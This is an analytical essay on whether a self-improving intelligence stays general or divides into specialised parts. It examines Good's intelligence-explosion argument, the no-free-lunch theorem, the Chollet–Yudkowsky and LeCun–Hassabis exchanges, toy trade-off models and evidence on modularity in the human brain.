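# Whether intelligence can keep improving itself or must divide into specialised parts

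## The question, its terms and the argument in steps

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn, until they far surpass human ability. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

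Good described a single machine, and much of the later writing is also about a single mind that grows. Some people doubt that it would stay single. Regions of the human brain do different work, and people specialise as surgeons, welders and tax lawyers. If greater ability always comes through this kind of division, a machine that kept improving would eventually become a collection of specialists instead of one general mind, and a gain by one specialist would not improve the others. Whether improvement would then stop or continue in a different form is a separate question.

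### Where division could break Good's argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into explicit steps, which makes the weak points easier to find. If the first machine more intelligent than any human being exceeds its maker by 10 per cent, it can make a machine at least 10 per cent better than itself, and that machine can do the same. After 49 such generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a gain of 10 per cent instead leads to a next gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on by halves, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

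Chalmers also considers whether the argument holds if there is no single quantity called intelligence. He thinks it does on two conditions. First, some ability must amplify itself, as programming skill might, since a better programmer can write a better programming system. Second, the abilities people care about, such as doing science or making peace, must improve along with it. If programming ability grows explosively while scientific ability stays the same, there is what he calls a correlation obstacle, which is very close to the worry about specialists.

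Chalmers's partial answer is that improving the self-amplifying ability need not directly improve the others, as long as it improves the ability to build systems that have them. A machine with no talent for medicine might still write an excellent diagnostic program. He leaves open how far different abilities improve together, though he suspects that enough of them do.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) further challenges the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. It criticises the "linear model", on which every intelligent being has a rough place on one scale from less to more intelligent. If that model is wrong, a system can have outstanding general intelligence and still fail at tasks that look obvious, and a high score on an IQ test is no reason to assume broad ability elsewhere. This gives reason to doubt both confident claims about an intelligence explosion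 and the view that a few odd failures prove a system is just a bundle of narrow tricks.

### The terms

General intelligence here means the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, across a wide range of real-world tasks. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) uses a similar working definition, the capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain given enough time and information. It also cautions that human intelligence is the only example available for study, and that even this example depends on teaching, institutions and incentives that no individual supplies. Universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment, is a much stronger requirement, and a mind can be generally intelligent without it.

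Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimisation means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. He illustrates "cross-domain" with bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams; a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

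A module is a part of a system that does one kind of work and has tighter connections within itself than to other parts, such as the spelling checker in a word processor. A sub-intelligence is a part that solves problems largely on its own, using information that the rest of the system lacks. For example, a bank's foreign branch is a sub-intelligence if it judges local borrowers itself, based on facts that head office does not know.

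Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes it from two more ordinary kinds of software. Self-modifying software rewrites its own code, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Self-improving software tunes itself to its job but keeps much the same basic algorithm, and soon runs into diminishing returns. Recursive self-improvement increases a system's ability to improve, so inventing a faster kind of memory would count but buying more memory would not. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also reserves the term for gains in the capacity to improve, rather than in task performance, and treats it as the mechanism that would drive an intelligence explosion.

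The word "improvement" is hard to apply to general-purpose software. Yampolskiy points out that a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is better.

"Self" is also hard to define. Yampolskiy asks what counts as the self that improves if each generation replaces most of the source code. Eryk Salvaggio raised the same question in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), in response to predictions that AI would soon match the best human AI researchers.

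Yudkowsky uses the word broadly, to include an AI that rewrites its own code, an AI that writes a successor, a population of AIs, and an AI that earns money to buy more server time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows it to cover a whole research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. In that paper, the defining feature is that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, though a better component does not necessarily make the whole arrangement better at research.

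The broad sense seems to be the right one, because the consequences Good had in mind do not depend on how many programs do the designing. In this sense, a team of specialists can improve itself recursively. Someone who thinks that division ends self-improvement therefore has to show not only that intelligence divides into a team, but that the team stops improving.

### Three claims in "intelligence fragments"

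People who write that intelligence fragments as it grows may mean any of these:

- The parts specialise: they do different work, each better at its own than at the others'.
- The parts lose unity: they no longer share enough information or aims to act as one agent.
- The whole reaches a ceiling: past some level of general ability, further effort brings no further rise.

A large hospital is specialised, yet it acts as one and keeps improving. Its radiologists and midwives do not do each other's work, but departments share one record for each patient, an agreed procedure settles who sees the patient next, and all the staff are trying to get the same person well. The hospital often improves by dividing further. When it opens a stroke unit, for example, stroke patients do better and the maternity ward is no worse.

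If the hospital's departments no longer share a record and each manages its own budget, radiology may see a shadow on a lung that the surgeon never hears about. The hospital has lost its unity, but it has not necessarily reached a ceiling, because cardiology can keep getting better at treating hearts. Patients with both heart disease and cancer get worse care, since treating them takes knowledge from both departments. Loss of unity therefore threatens general ability, but how badly depends on how many problems need more than one specialty.

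Self-improvement can reach a ceiling without the system dividing into specialised parts. Yampolskiy gives the example of a programmer who takes a program that speeds up other programs and runs it on its own source code. To use illustrative figures, the first pass might yield a gain of 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent. After a few more passes the program stops improving, though it is still a single program.

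### The argument in numbered premises

With the three claims apart, the case for fragmentation looks like this:

1. Resources are finite and no method is best at everything, so higher performance needs specialised parts.
2. As the system grows, coordination costs (the time, effort and error spent on keeping the parts in step) rise until the parts work largely alone.
3. Gains in one part do not carry over to the rest.
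4. Therefore self-improvement ends in a collection of specialists and not in an ever more general mind.

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, holds a very strong form of premise 1. His iron law is that whatever program makes a mind clever about one thing makes it stupid about others. He infers that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence and that adding transistors or neurons will not produce one. In his account, evolution built minds by bundling "idiot savants", programs for such things as spatial relations, facial expressions and contagion. Bundling them expands the area in which the mind is clever and shrinks, but never eliminates, the area in which it is stupid. In this short essay, Tooby offers the law more as a lesson from his field than as something he proves. He also wrote before large language models, which now provide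 a test of it.

Tooby's list of what coordination involves also bears on premise 2. The system has to know which problems each program helps with and which it makes worse. Programs that store information in different ways need common formats and some means of translation. The system also needs rules about which program overrides which. Halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, for example, Tooby's terror of falling interfered with the climbing he had to do to reach safety. None of this shows that coordination must get harder until the parts separate. An AI that improves itself can also improve the way its parts communicate, so premise 2 requires the difficulty of coordination to grow faster than the system learns to reduce it.

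A 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, quantifies this with a toy model. The model scores a system from 0 to 100 on each of three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, and multiplies the scores to get the system's power. It assumes that the first three systems below take equal effort to build.

| System | Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
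| Even generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists, joined badly | 21, 21, 5 | 2,205 |
| The same two, joined without loss | 100, 100, 5 | 50,000 |

Multiplication normally favours the all-rounder, since one low score lowers the whole product. The specialist still wins in this model because depth in one ability is so easy to gain. The fourth row shows the post's assumption that networking two different specialists makes the pair weaker than either was alone. The last row is not in the post, but it follows from the same rule and shows how much the result depends on that assumption. If specialists combine well, a collection of them beats every other design by a wide margin and is well on the way to being general. The post gives no derivation of the loss from networking, and its author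 remained convinced that general intelligence is possible.

A commenter on the post objected that people learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution had produced any species with a built-in gift for either. This looks like a general ability that specialises on demand. The post's author replied that a minimum of understanding and planning can achieve a lot, and that human society took a long time to reach its present power by building on the past. The reply is fair, but in making it the author concedes that this minimum exists.

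Salvaggio gives the most current version of premise 3. He traces much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to a training method that rewards a model for answers a computer can check. Code can be checked this way, and it is also where hopes of recursive self-improvement are highest. He argues, correctly, that this progress does not show that models are advancing in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Whether they are advancing in those abilities anyway depends on transfer, the amount by which getting better at one task makes a system better at others, which people can measure.

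Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a collection of specialists can grow by adding specialists. Tooby thinks there is ample room for this, since evolution has tried only a tiny share of the possible programs and left a "limitless wealth" of new ones for engineers to build. The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, goes further and describes recursive improvement without a unitary agent. In his model, many AI services perform different tasks, including AI research and the development of new services, and their combined range approaches everything that people want done. Specialisation sets no ceiling in this model. A ceiling would require a further premise, for example that useful new specialists run out, or that the burden of connecting each new one eventually outweighs its contribution.

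### Compact and ensemble intelligence

A disagreement about what general intelligence is made of underlies the premises. Another LessWrong post, *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, names and defines the two positions. In that post, "compact" means roughly "non-composite".

The compact hypothesis is that some optimisation methods work efficiently across the domains the real world contains and are not assemblies of narrower methods. They need not work in domains that never come up. They must be efficient because random search will eventually find the answer in any finite search space, and nobody would call it intelligent. The ensemble hypothesis is that methods of that kind are hopelessly inefficient, are not general in the sense that matters, or do not exist. Efficient work across domains then comes from joining many narrow methods, and the general part of the mind is whatever selects them,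 generates new ones and combines their results. The post treats the two hypotheses as ends of a spectrum.

The two possibilities differ in how much learning transfers between domains. If intelligence is compact, a system that gets better at predicting one domain reliably gets better at predicting others. If it is an ensemble, the system mostly has to learn each domain separately, so the post's author expects much slower improvement. The author leans towards the ensemble view, largely because the human brain looks like an ensemble, but describes the whole post as exploratory and unconfident.

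A commenter on the post thought two categories were too few and proposed three. A "simple" intelligence applies one process to everything. A "universally adaptable" one needs special processes for special tasks but can make them as required. An "ensemble specialized" one has a fixed stock of special processes and can do little beyond them. The post had grouped the last two together, but the commenter held that for many purposes the distinction between them is the important one, because anything that makes an adaptable mind better at making special processes helps it in many domains at once. The author replied that the adaptable kind was the one intended all along, and that such an improvement mostly helps a mind learn new domains faster and doesn't make it more accurate in every domain it already knows.

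The commenter has the stronger argument, at least about self-improvement. General intelligence includes the ability to learn to do things well, so a system that becomes faster at learning new domains has become more generally intelligent, even if its chess has not changed. The argument from fragmentation works only if the mind, besides being an ensemble of specialists, has a more or less fixed stock of them or stops getting better at making new ones.

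Yudkowsky leans towards the compact side, expecting better low-level algorithms, larger brains and faster processing to help across domains. Chalmers leans the same way, but more cautiously. Tooby and Drexler are firmly on the ensemble side, and Drexler would build broad capability out of services. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in an essay that The New Atlantis summarises, denies that people have general-purpose minds or that AIs will have them. *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* attributes earlier leaps in intelligence to new social units of thinking.

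The next two sections examine premise 1, which is partly mathematical and partly biological. The first covers whether any intelligence can be good at everything, and the second covers how far the human brain relies on special-purpose parts. The sections on why growing systems divide and on the division of knowledge among people examine premise 2. The section on specialisation inside AI models and among AI agents tests premises 1 and 2 on machines, and the comparison of general with specialised AI systems tests premise 3. The section on recursive self-improvement examines the step from the premises to the conclusion, and the section on alignment covers what division would mean for keeping such systems safe.

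## Whether any intelligence can be good at everything

Premise 1 rests on the claims that no method is best at everything and that resources are finite. Critics of general intelligence often treat these as one claim, but they are independent. A mathematical theorem supports the first, and it applies even to a machine with unlimited speed and memory. The second does not depend on that theorem.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

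Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied the search for good points in a finite set. A baker who can choose among 20 oven temperatures and 30 baking times, for example, has 600 points to search, each with a score for taste. A "problem" is any possible assignment of scores to points, including assignments with no pattern at all. A search method looks at one point at a time and uses what it has found so far to choose the next. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two methods a and b, and any number of looks m,

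Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where both sums run over every possible problem f, and d is any sequence of scores that a method might see in m looks.

Averaged over all possible problems, every search method has the same chance of finding any given sequence of scores. Any measure of success that depends only on those scores therefore has the same average for every method. If a method beats random search on some problems, it must do worse than random search on the others by the same total amount.

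The proof assumes a finite number of points and scores, which is true of anything a digital computer can store. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the result fails except in a few extreme cases. The proof also counts only how many new points a method checks, not how long it spends choosing them. Most importantly for the debate about minds, it gives every possible problem equal weight.

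### A case small enough to count

Each of three boxes either holds a coin (1) or is empty (0), so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens one box at a time and stops at the first coin or after the third box.

| Boxes 1, 2, 3 | Looks if the order is 1, 2, 3 | Looks if the order is 3, 1, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
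| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

Both orders need 1.75 looks on average, and so does every other order. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* contains a formula that gives the same answer. If n out of N points hold what the searcher wants, any method needs (N + 1)/(n + 1) looks on average over all such problems. With three boxes, that is 2 looks when there is one coin, 4/3 when there are two and 1 when there are three. When all the boxes are empty, every method needs 3 looks.

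If box 3 holds a coin whenever any box does, only five of the eight arrangements are possible: 000, 001, 011, 101 and 111. Over these five, starting at box 3 takes 1.4 looks on average, while going in order from box 1 takes 2.0. Starting at box 3 is worse on the other three arrangements, taking 7 looks in total against 4, but this does no harm because those arrangements never occur.

### What structure in the world changes

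Very little structure in the problems is enough to stop the theorem from applying. Igel and Toussaint explain that it holds for a set of equally likely problems only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the contents of the boxes always gives another arrangement in the set. The five arrangements above fail this test because they include 001 but not 100. By Igel and Toussaint's count, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of three-box arrangements pass. With four boxes, 31 of 65,535 pass, and the share keeps falling towards zero as boxes are added. Even a limit on how sharply neighbouring points can differ is enough to make a set fail. Baking has such a limit, since one more minute in the oven rarely turns the best cake into the worst.

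But structure only helps a searcher whose method fits it. Someone who knows that the boxes follow some rule, but not which rule, has no reason to start at box 3. Starting at box 1 and going in order would take 2.0 looks, compared with 1.75 if there were no structure. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses this point against people who dismiss the theorem because real problems are not uniformly distributed, since knowing only that is not enough to choose a method.

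Wolpert illustrates the theorem with cross-validation, which scientists and engineers often use to choose between methods. They test each method on data not used to develop it and keep the one that does best. The opposite rule keeps the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two rules do equally well. If the theorem were a good reason to give up on general intelligence, it would be an equally good reason to stop testing theories against new observations.

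*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that a mind cannot learn from experience alone which structure the world has. Learning which problems to expect is itself a learning problem, so the theorem applies to it too, and past problems put no constraint on the next one unless the learner starts with some bias. The same limit applies to evolution. In the paper's toy model, creatures survive each day only if they respond correctly to that day's input. If the first population is a uniform sample of all possible response rules, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

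The bias they recommend favours patterns that a short program can produce, given all the information the learner already has. Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor built on this bias, considers every possible program and gives short ones more weight. They prove that a rival can beat it only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that the ideal predictor lacks, apart from a small constant. A specialist therefore does better only by having extra information, and a generalist with access to the same information would catch up. This shows that breadth alone need not reduce accuracy much. It is not a design for a mind, because no computer can run Solomonoff induction and the proof ignores time and memory.

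The theorem is also limited as support for premise 1 because it gives no reason to divide a mind into specialised parts. A team of specialists, together with the rule for deciding which of them handles a problem, is a search method. Averaged over all possible problems, it does exactly as well as a single compact method or random search.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the "no free lunch" theorem in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems. He added that every known intelligent system is highly specialised, as an octopus is in being an octopus and a human in being human. He asked whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would even learn to use its eight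 limbs.

Yudkowsky replied on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considers the theorem trivial and thinks that citing it about the limits of AI is "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky himself argues that nobody needs a mind that works in every possible universe, because ours has a great deal of order and some methods exploit more of it than others.

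He illustrates this with rules for predicting coin flips. A very specialised rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the coin's bias from past flips: after M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). On a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the specialised rule does slightly better. A common way to score forecasts gives a penalty of one bit for an outcome that was forecast with a chance of one half, two bits for one forecast with a chance of one quarter, and so on. Over 1,000 flips, the specialised rule's lead can never exceed about 10 bits. If the coin lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, the specialised rule ends up about 1,400 bits behind.

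A person is more general than Laplace's rule. A person shown the sequence HTTHTTHTT soon sees the pattern and predicts every flip after that, while Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads. Solomonoff induction would be more general still. From Laplace's rule to a person to Solomonoff induction, each method covers more of the patterns that the real world produces than the one before it, and does only slightly worse on a coin that has no pattern.

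Yudkowsky replies to the octopus example that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot. The part of the human brain that controls movement may well be too narrow to run an octopus's body. But people could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a console, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

This reply to Chollet's use of the theorem succeeds. A human would fail in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but that doesn't limit what a mind can do in this one. Yudkowsky claims no more than that, and says his reply does not make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. An argument about coins cannot settle how much knowledge transfers between real tasks.

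### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

Two leading AI researchers had the same dispute in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that human generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports.

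Hassabis accepted the theorem's practical point, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he held that brains are extremely general, because they approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, and even build a Boeing 747.

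LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing the two ideas, because they think humans have neither. They argue that even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, it has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". People feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, and a program that plays far better is not particularly hard to write.

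The objection about Turing machines is correct, because a system that could learn something only with unlimited time may never learn it. Hassabis's "in theory" includes many things that no brain will ever do. But general intelligence only has to cover a wide range of real-world tasks, so the size of the space of all possible problems is irrelevant. Carlsen's chess is not evidence against general intelligence either, because it shows only that people reach a modest level in one game. The invention of chess and aircraft shows how wide a range of things people can learn.

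Much of the remaining disagreement is over the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task they can do and to do useful tasks they cannot. They decline to call this general because it does not cover everything, yet it is broader than most definitions of general intelligence, including the one used in the premises. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) is open to the same reply. It uses the theorem to argue that any claim to general learning presupposes a particular distribution of tasks. That is true, and real-world tasks are such a distribution.

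### Trade-offs under a finite budget

The argument from finite resources still holds despite these replies. Kelly made a version of it in 2017, in an essay on what he called the myth of superhuman AI. He appealed to an engineering maxim, "You can only have tradeoffs," rather than to the theorem. He compared a mind that tries to do everything to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well. He also rejected the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, so it is ahead of people in that respect and behind in others.

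In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, computer scientist Edward Felten argued that even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can still be ahead on all of them. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each. Kelly is right that there is no single scale, but it doesn't follow that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A mind has to give up some of one ability to gain more of another only when it is already making the best possible use of what it has.

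The neuroscientist Erik Hoel went further than Kelly in an essay first published in July 2017 on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He cited the theorem but chose not to rely on it, because it treats all possible problems alike. He instead proposed a looser "No Free Lunch principle", which says that adapting a system to one thing handicaps it at another, and applied it to evolution, engineering and intelligence. He argued that nobody could design an organism that withstands more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, multiplies faster than any microbe and hunts better than a pack of orcas. Likewise, he argued, no single mind could be best at everything, and specialists would outcompete any generalist that was merely adequate.

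The impossible organism is a good argument against a mind that is the best at everything at once, but a poor one against a mind that is better than people at everything, since people are nowhere near the best possible at most things. A reader of the essay made this objection, noting that the theorem has not stopped people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Similarly, machines can be very fast by human standards while staying far below the speed of light. Hoel cited a study in which no game-playing program did well across a whole range of computer games. In a later note he conceded that single agents now did well at many tasks, and that he expected human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks that true superintelligence is impossible.

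Goldfeder and colleagues state the argument most sharply. With finite energy, an approach that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because spreading it that widely leaves each task with a share approaching zero. They also point out that planning becomes intractable very quickly in the worst case. An agent can avoid that case by restricting the situations it has to plan for and exploiting their regularities.

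The division by infinity works against universal intelligence, but it works against general intelligence only if each task needs its own share of the energy. A child who learns to read can use that skill in history, law and cookery without learning it again. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure, and that it does harm when they compete for the same capacity. A generalist's disadvantage therefore depends on how much learning transfers between tasks. Theory alone doesn't settle whether specialised AI systems beat general ones, but people can test it.

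The coin example leaves out the main drawback of breadth, which is the extra computation it requires. Ebtekar and colleagues set out a standard result about mixtures of predictors. Suppose a system contains 1,000 specialist forecasters, gives them equal weight at first and shifts weight towards those whose forecasts come true. It will trail the best of them by at most about 10 bits in total, however long it runs. Such a generalist therefore forecasts almost as well as the best specialist, but it has to run all 1,000 forecasters to make each forecast.

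A real system can use fewer resources by finding methods that serve many tasks, or by working out which specialist a task needs and running only that one. The second solution is specialisation within a single system, and some large AI models use a form of it. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this when they doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at proteins unless it "internally recovers specialization". With that exception, their argument supports specialised parts inside a general system as much as it supports separate specialist systems. Finite resources are therefore a good reason to expect some specialisation in any capable mind, but not to expect the parts to stop working as a single system.

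### Whether a growing mind faces the same choice

Stuart Armstrong's toy model in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* shows what assumption a trade-off argument needs. The model ranks three systems by multiplying each one's scores together. The social specialist (100, 5, 5) beats the partial specialist (20, 20, 5) and the even generalist (10, 10, 10), but Armstrong assumes that all three take the same effort to build.

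The result depends on that last assumption. To turn the generalist into the partial specialist, a designer trades 5 science points for 20 points elsewhere. Turning the partial specialist into the social specialist trades 15 spatial points for 80 social ones. If points instead traded one for one, with a total of 30, the generalist would still have a power of 1,000, but a specialist with (20, 5, 5) would have only 500. Armstrong offers two reasons why specialising might gain so many points. Adding spatial ability could upset a delicate balance in a social mind, or self-improvement could be easier in a narrow domain. Either is possible, but he presents them as suppositions.

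The model also assumes a fixed budget, but a mind that improves itself can acquire more computers and get more out of the ones it has. Suppose this growth multiplies every score by the same factor, but no score can exceed 100, the top of Armstrong's scale.

| Growth factor | Even generalist | Partial specialist | Social specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 10,000 |
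| 3 | 27,000 | 54,000 | 22,500 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

The social specialist starts first but is last by the time its resources have tripled, because it has no room left to improve in its best ability. After tenfold growth, the even generalist is ahead. A sensible specialist would have moved its effort into its weaker abilities long before then, and so become more general.

The reversal depends on the limit of 100. Without it, every power in a row would grow by the same factor and the social specialist would stay ahead for ever. The outcome therefore depends on whether returns diminish faster within each ability than for the mind as a whole. In some fields they must, since a forecaster cannot be more than 100 per cent accurate and a perfect player of noughts and crosses has nothing left to learn. In a field as open-ended as mathematics, specialising could keep bringing gains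 for a very long time.

Even then, the specialist can gain general ability. If the limit is removed and its resources double, the social specialist scores (200, 10, 10), matching the original generalist in spatial and scientific ability and far exceeding it in social ability. A trade-off at a fixed budget determines how a mind should divide its resources, but it does not limit general ability as the budget grows.

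Software may also escape a constraint that binds animals. Hoel's reader suggested that an AI could temporarily change its architecture to suit the current task. A squirrel cannot give up its memory of where it buried acorns to become good at chess, but a computer can replace one program with another. It still has to choose what to be good at at any given time, and it needs storage for the programs and time to switch between them. These demands are greatest when a task requires several specialties at once.

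## Specialised and general systems in the human brain

The human brain supports a very wide range of abilities within tight limits on space and energy. Tooby treats it as the prime example of a mind built from specialised parts. Whether that description is right depends partly on what counts as a specialised part, because psychologists have used the word "module" for several different things.

### Fodor's modules

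The philosopher Jerry Fodor began the modern debate with a 1983 book. *Modularity of Mind* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) lists the nine features he gave for modules. A module deals with one kind of subject matter, switches on automatically, keeps its intermediate steps inaccessible to the rest of the mind, works fast, uses only its own information, produces simple outputs, occupies fixed brain circuits, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. A system needs most of these features to a fair degree to count as a module, so a part of the mind can be specialised without being a module in Fodor's sense.

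For Fodor, the most important feature of a specialised system was that it uses only its own information, which he called encapsulation. The standard example is visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the knowledge that they are equal does not seem to reach the system that judges length.

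Fodor thought that the systems for perception and language were modules, but that the central systems, which settle what to believe and do, were not. Someone who hears a noise at night and wonders about burglars may draw on what they know about the cat, the wind or the age of the boiler. Any belief can be relevant to any other, and people also prefer explanations that fit simply with everything else they believe. A module, which can consult only its own store of information, could not reason like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes this argument as hard to resist. Fodor's theory therefore gives no support to the idea that minds consist entirely of specialised systems.

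Encapsulation seems to be a matter of degree. Some critics think even perception is less sealed off than Fodor supposed. In one experiment, listeners heard a sentence in which a cough replaced the first sound of a word ending in "eel". They heard "wheel" if the sentence went on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentioned an orange. Other apparent cases have not held up so well. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one, which suggested that effort changes what people see. The effect disappeared when later experimenters asked people to judge only how far away the target looked.

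### Massive modularity

Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides extended the idea of modules to the whole mind, including reasoning and planning. They argued that human ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food and choosing mates, and that specialised systems solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones. They concluded that natural selection would have filled the mind with specialised systems. The claim that specialised systems perform better is doubtful. The philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out that a few general devices with access to a library of specialised programs might do equally well, much as one cook with a shelf of recipes can replace a separate cook for every dish.

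The philosopher Peter Carruthers gave the fullest defence of massive modularity. One of his arguments is that a complex organism can evolve only if selection can change each part without disturbing the others. But some traits can't change independently. The number of lungs depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical, and there is evidence that evolution cannot freely enlarge one brain area without changing the rest.

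Carruthers also argued that a mental process with access to everything a person knows would take far too long, so every process must lack access to some of that knowledge. But a process can have access to information without searching all of it, just as a reader with a good catalogue can find the right books in a library without opening the rest.

A mind made only of specialists also needs some way to send each problem to the right one. Fodor thought that this would take a general-purpose part, which would contradict the claim that every part is specialised. The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett replied that the parts could post their results in a shared workspace, where each specialist would take up only the information that fits it, as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape. Coordination therefore need not require a part that understands every specialty. The mind must also combine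 the specialists' results. Planning a dinner for one's employer, for example, involves food, money and social rank. Carruthers suggested that language combines them.

To make massive modularity plausible, Carruthers had to drop encapsulation and most of Fodor's other features from the definition of a module. *Modularity in cognition* (2006) goes further and defines modules by functional specialisation alone. Under this weaker definition, massive modularity is compatible with a mind whose parts share information freely. It would then be a claim about specialisation that doesn't imply any loss of unity.

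There is also little direct evidence for modules in high-level thought. For example, evolutionary psychologists proposed a special mechanism for reasoning about social exchange, but the patients who have trouble with such reasoning also have other social difficulties.

### Faces, objects and sentences

The case for specialisation is much stronger in perception and language. Neurologists look for double dissociations, in which one patient has lost ability A and kept B while another has lost B and kept A. One patient who has lost only A is not enough to show that the abilities depend on separate systems, because A might be harder than B, and a damaged general system would fail at the harder task first.

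Face recognition shows why a second patient with the opposite impairment matters. Several people have lost the ability to recognise faces after brain damage but can still recognise other things. This could be simply because faces all share the same basic layout and so are harder to tell apart than other objects. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* notes two cases that weaken this explanation. CK, a man with acquired brain damage, and AW, a patient whose condition was developmental, could both identify faces despite serious trouble with everyday objects.

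Evidence from people who have had face blindness since childhood is harder to interpret. *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, which studied only 10 face-blind people, found that their trouble with faces went together with trouble with objects. It also criticised earlier reports of people who had trouble only with faces. In the most convincing of those reports, two of seven people recognised cars, houses, tools and other objects with normal accuracy, but abnormally slowly. Two of the researchers behind the 10-person study later repeated it with 21 new face-blind participants. *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition* (Gerlach and Starrfelt, 2024) reports that this new group performed within the normal range with objects. At least some people therefore seem to have a problem specific to faces.

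In brain imaging, the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responds strongly to faces. But it also responds to cars and birds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as evidence that most sizeable brain regions serve more than one purpose. Broca's area, long regarded as the seat of speech, is also involved in recognising and ordering actions.

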